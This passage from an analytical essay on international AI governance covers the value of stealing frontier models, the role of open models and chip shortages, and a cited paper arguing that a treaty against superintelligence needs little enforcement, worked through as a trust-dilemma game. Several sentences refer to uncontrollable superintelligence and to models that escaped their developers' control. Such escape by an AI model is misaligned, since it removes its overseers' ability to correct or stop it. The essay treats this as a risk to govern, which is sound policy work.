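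V is the stolen model's advantage over whatever the state could obtain without stealing. North Korea can already download Kimi K3, so it gains from stealing an American model only if that model is better for its purposes, and only by the difference. Open models therefore make theft less attractive while giving outsiders more capability. An agreement that also restricted open models would give outsiders less capability but make a successful theft more valuable. A chip shortage also reduces V, most of all for a state that wants to train a successor to the stolen model.

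A stolen model also loses value as defenders prepare for it. If a government learns that North Korea has a model that is good at finding software flaws, it can use the same model to find and repair those flaws first. This works against only some uses, and only if developers and governments act quickly, but it doesn't require cooperation from North Korea or China.

### States that fear superintelligence

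*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a treaty against building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task, might need little enforcement. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to build superintelligence first. They assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, the paper argues, a race could provoke a war, produce a system nobody can control, or give a few people control of the winning state, so each government should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

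One analysis models the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In its example, both states get 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state that believes the other will hold back with probability *x* expects 10*x* points from holding back and 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*, from racing. Holding back is better if *x* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Even very imperfect inspections could provide that much trust.

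The result changes if one state does not share the fear. Suppose its leaders think they could control the system and would get 12 points from racing alone instead of 2. They now expect 12*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 11*x*, from racing, which is more than the 10*x* they expect from holding back, however much they trust the other side. To make them hold back, other states would have to impose an expected penalty of more than 1 + *x* points, a threshold that reaches 2 points if the leaders are certain the other side will comply. Enforcement matters again, and its strength depends on the same p, q and ΔS as before.

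Katzke and Futerman assume that states are informed and rational in order to criticise the case for racing, but they do not argue that every government is. They also give an example in which fear of losing control does not deter a government. It sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that a rival will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. A state such as North Korea, which trusts almost no other government, could reason the same way even if it understood the danger.

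A stolen frontier model also may not be a superintelligence, so a government that fears uncontrollable AI could still want one to find weaknesses in South Korean banks. Katzke and Futerman think agreements covering military AI in general are unlikely to succeed because inspectors cannot easily distinguish AI's military uses from its civilian ones. They are more hopeful about agreements on superintelligence because they expect building it to require enormous, visible data centres. A state running a stolen model on sixteen chips would be harder to detect because it would not need such data centres.

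Members could try to make other governments fear that a stolen model could act against them, by sharing evidence of models that escaped their developers' control. This would cost less than sanctions, and might lower V for a government that came to share the fear. But the warning would come from states that already have frontier models and want the outsider to do without one, so the outsider's leaders might see the warning as a trick.
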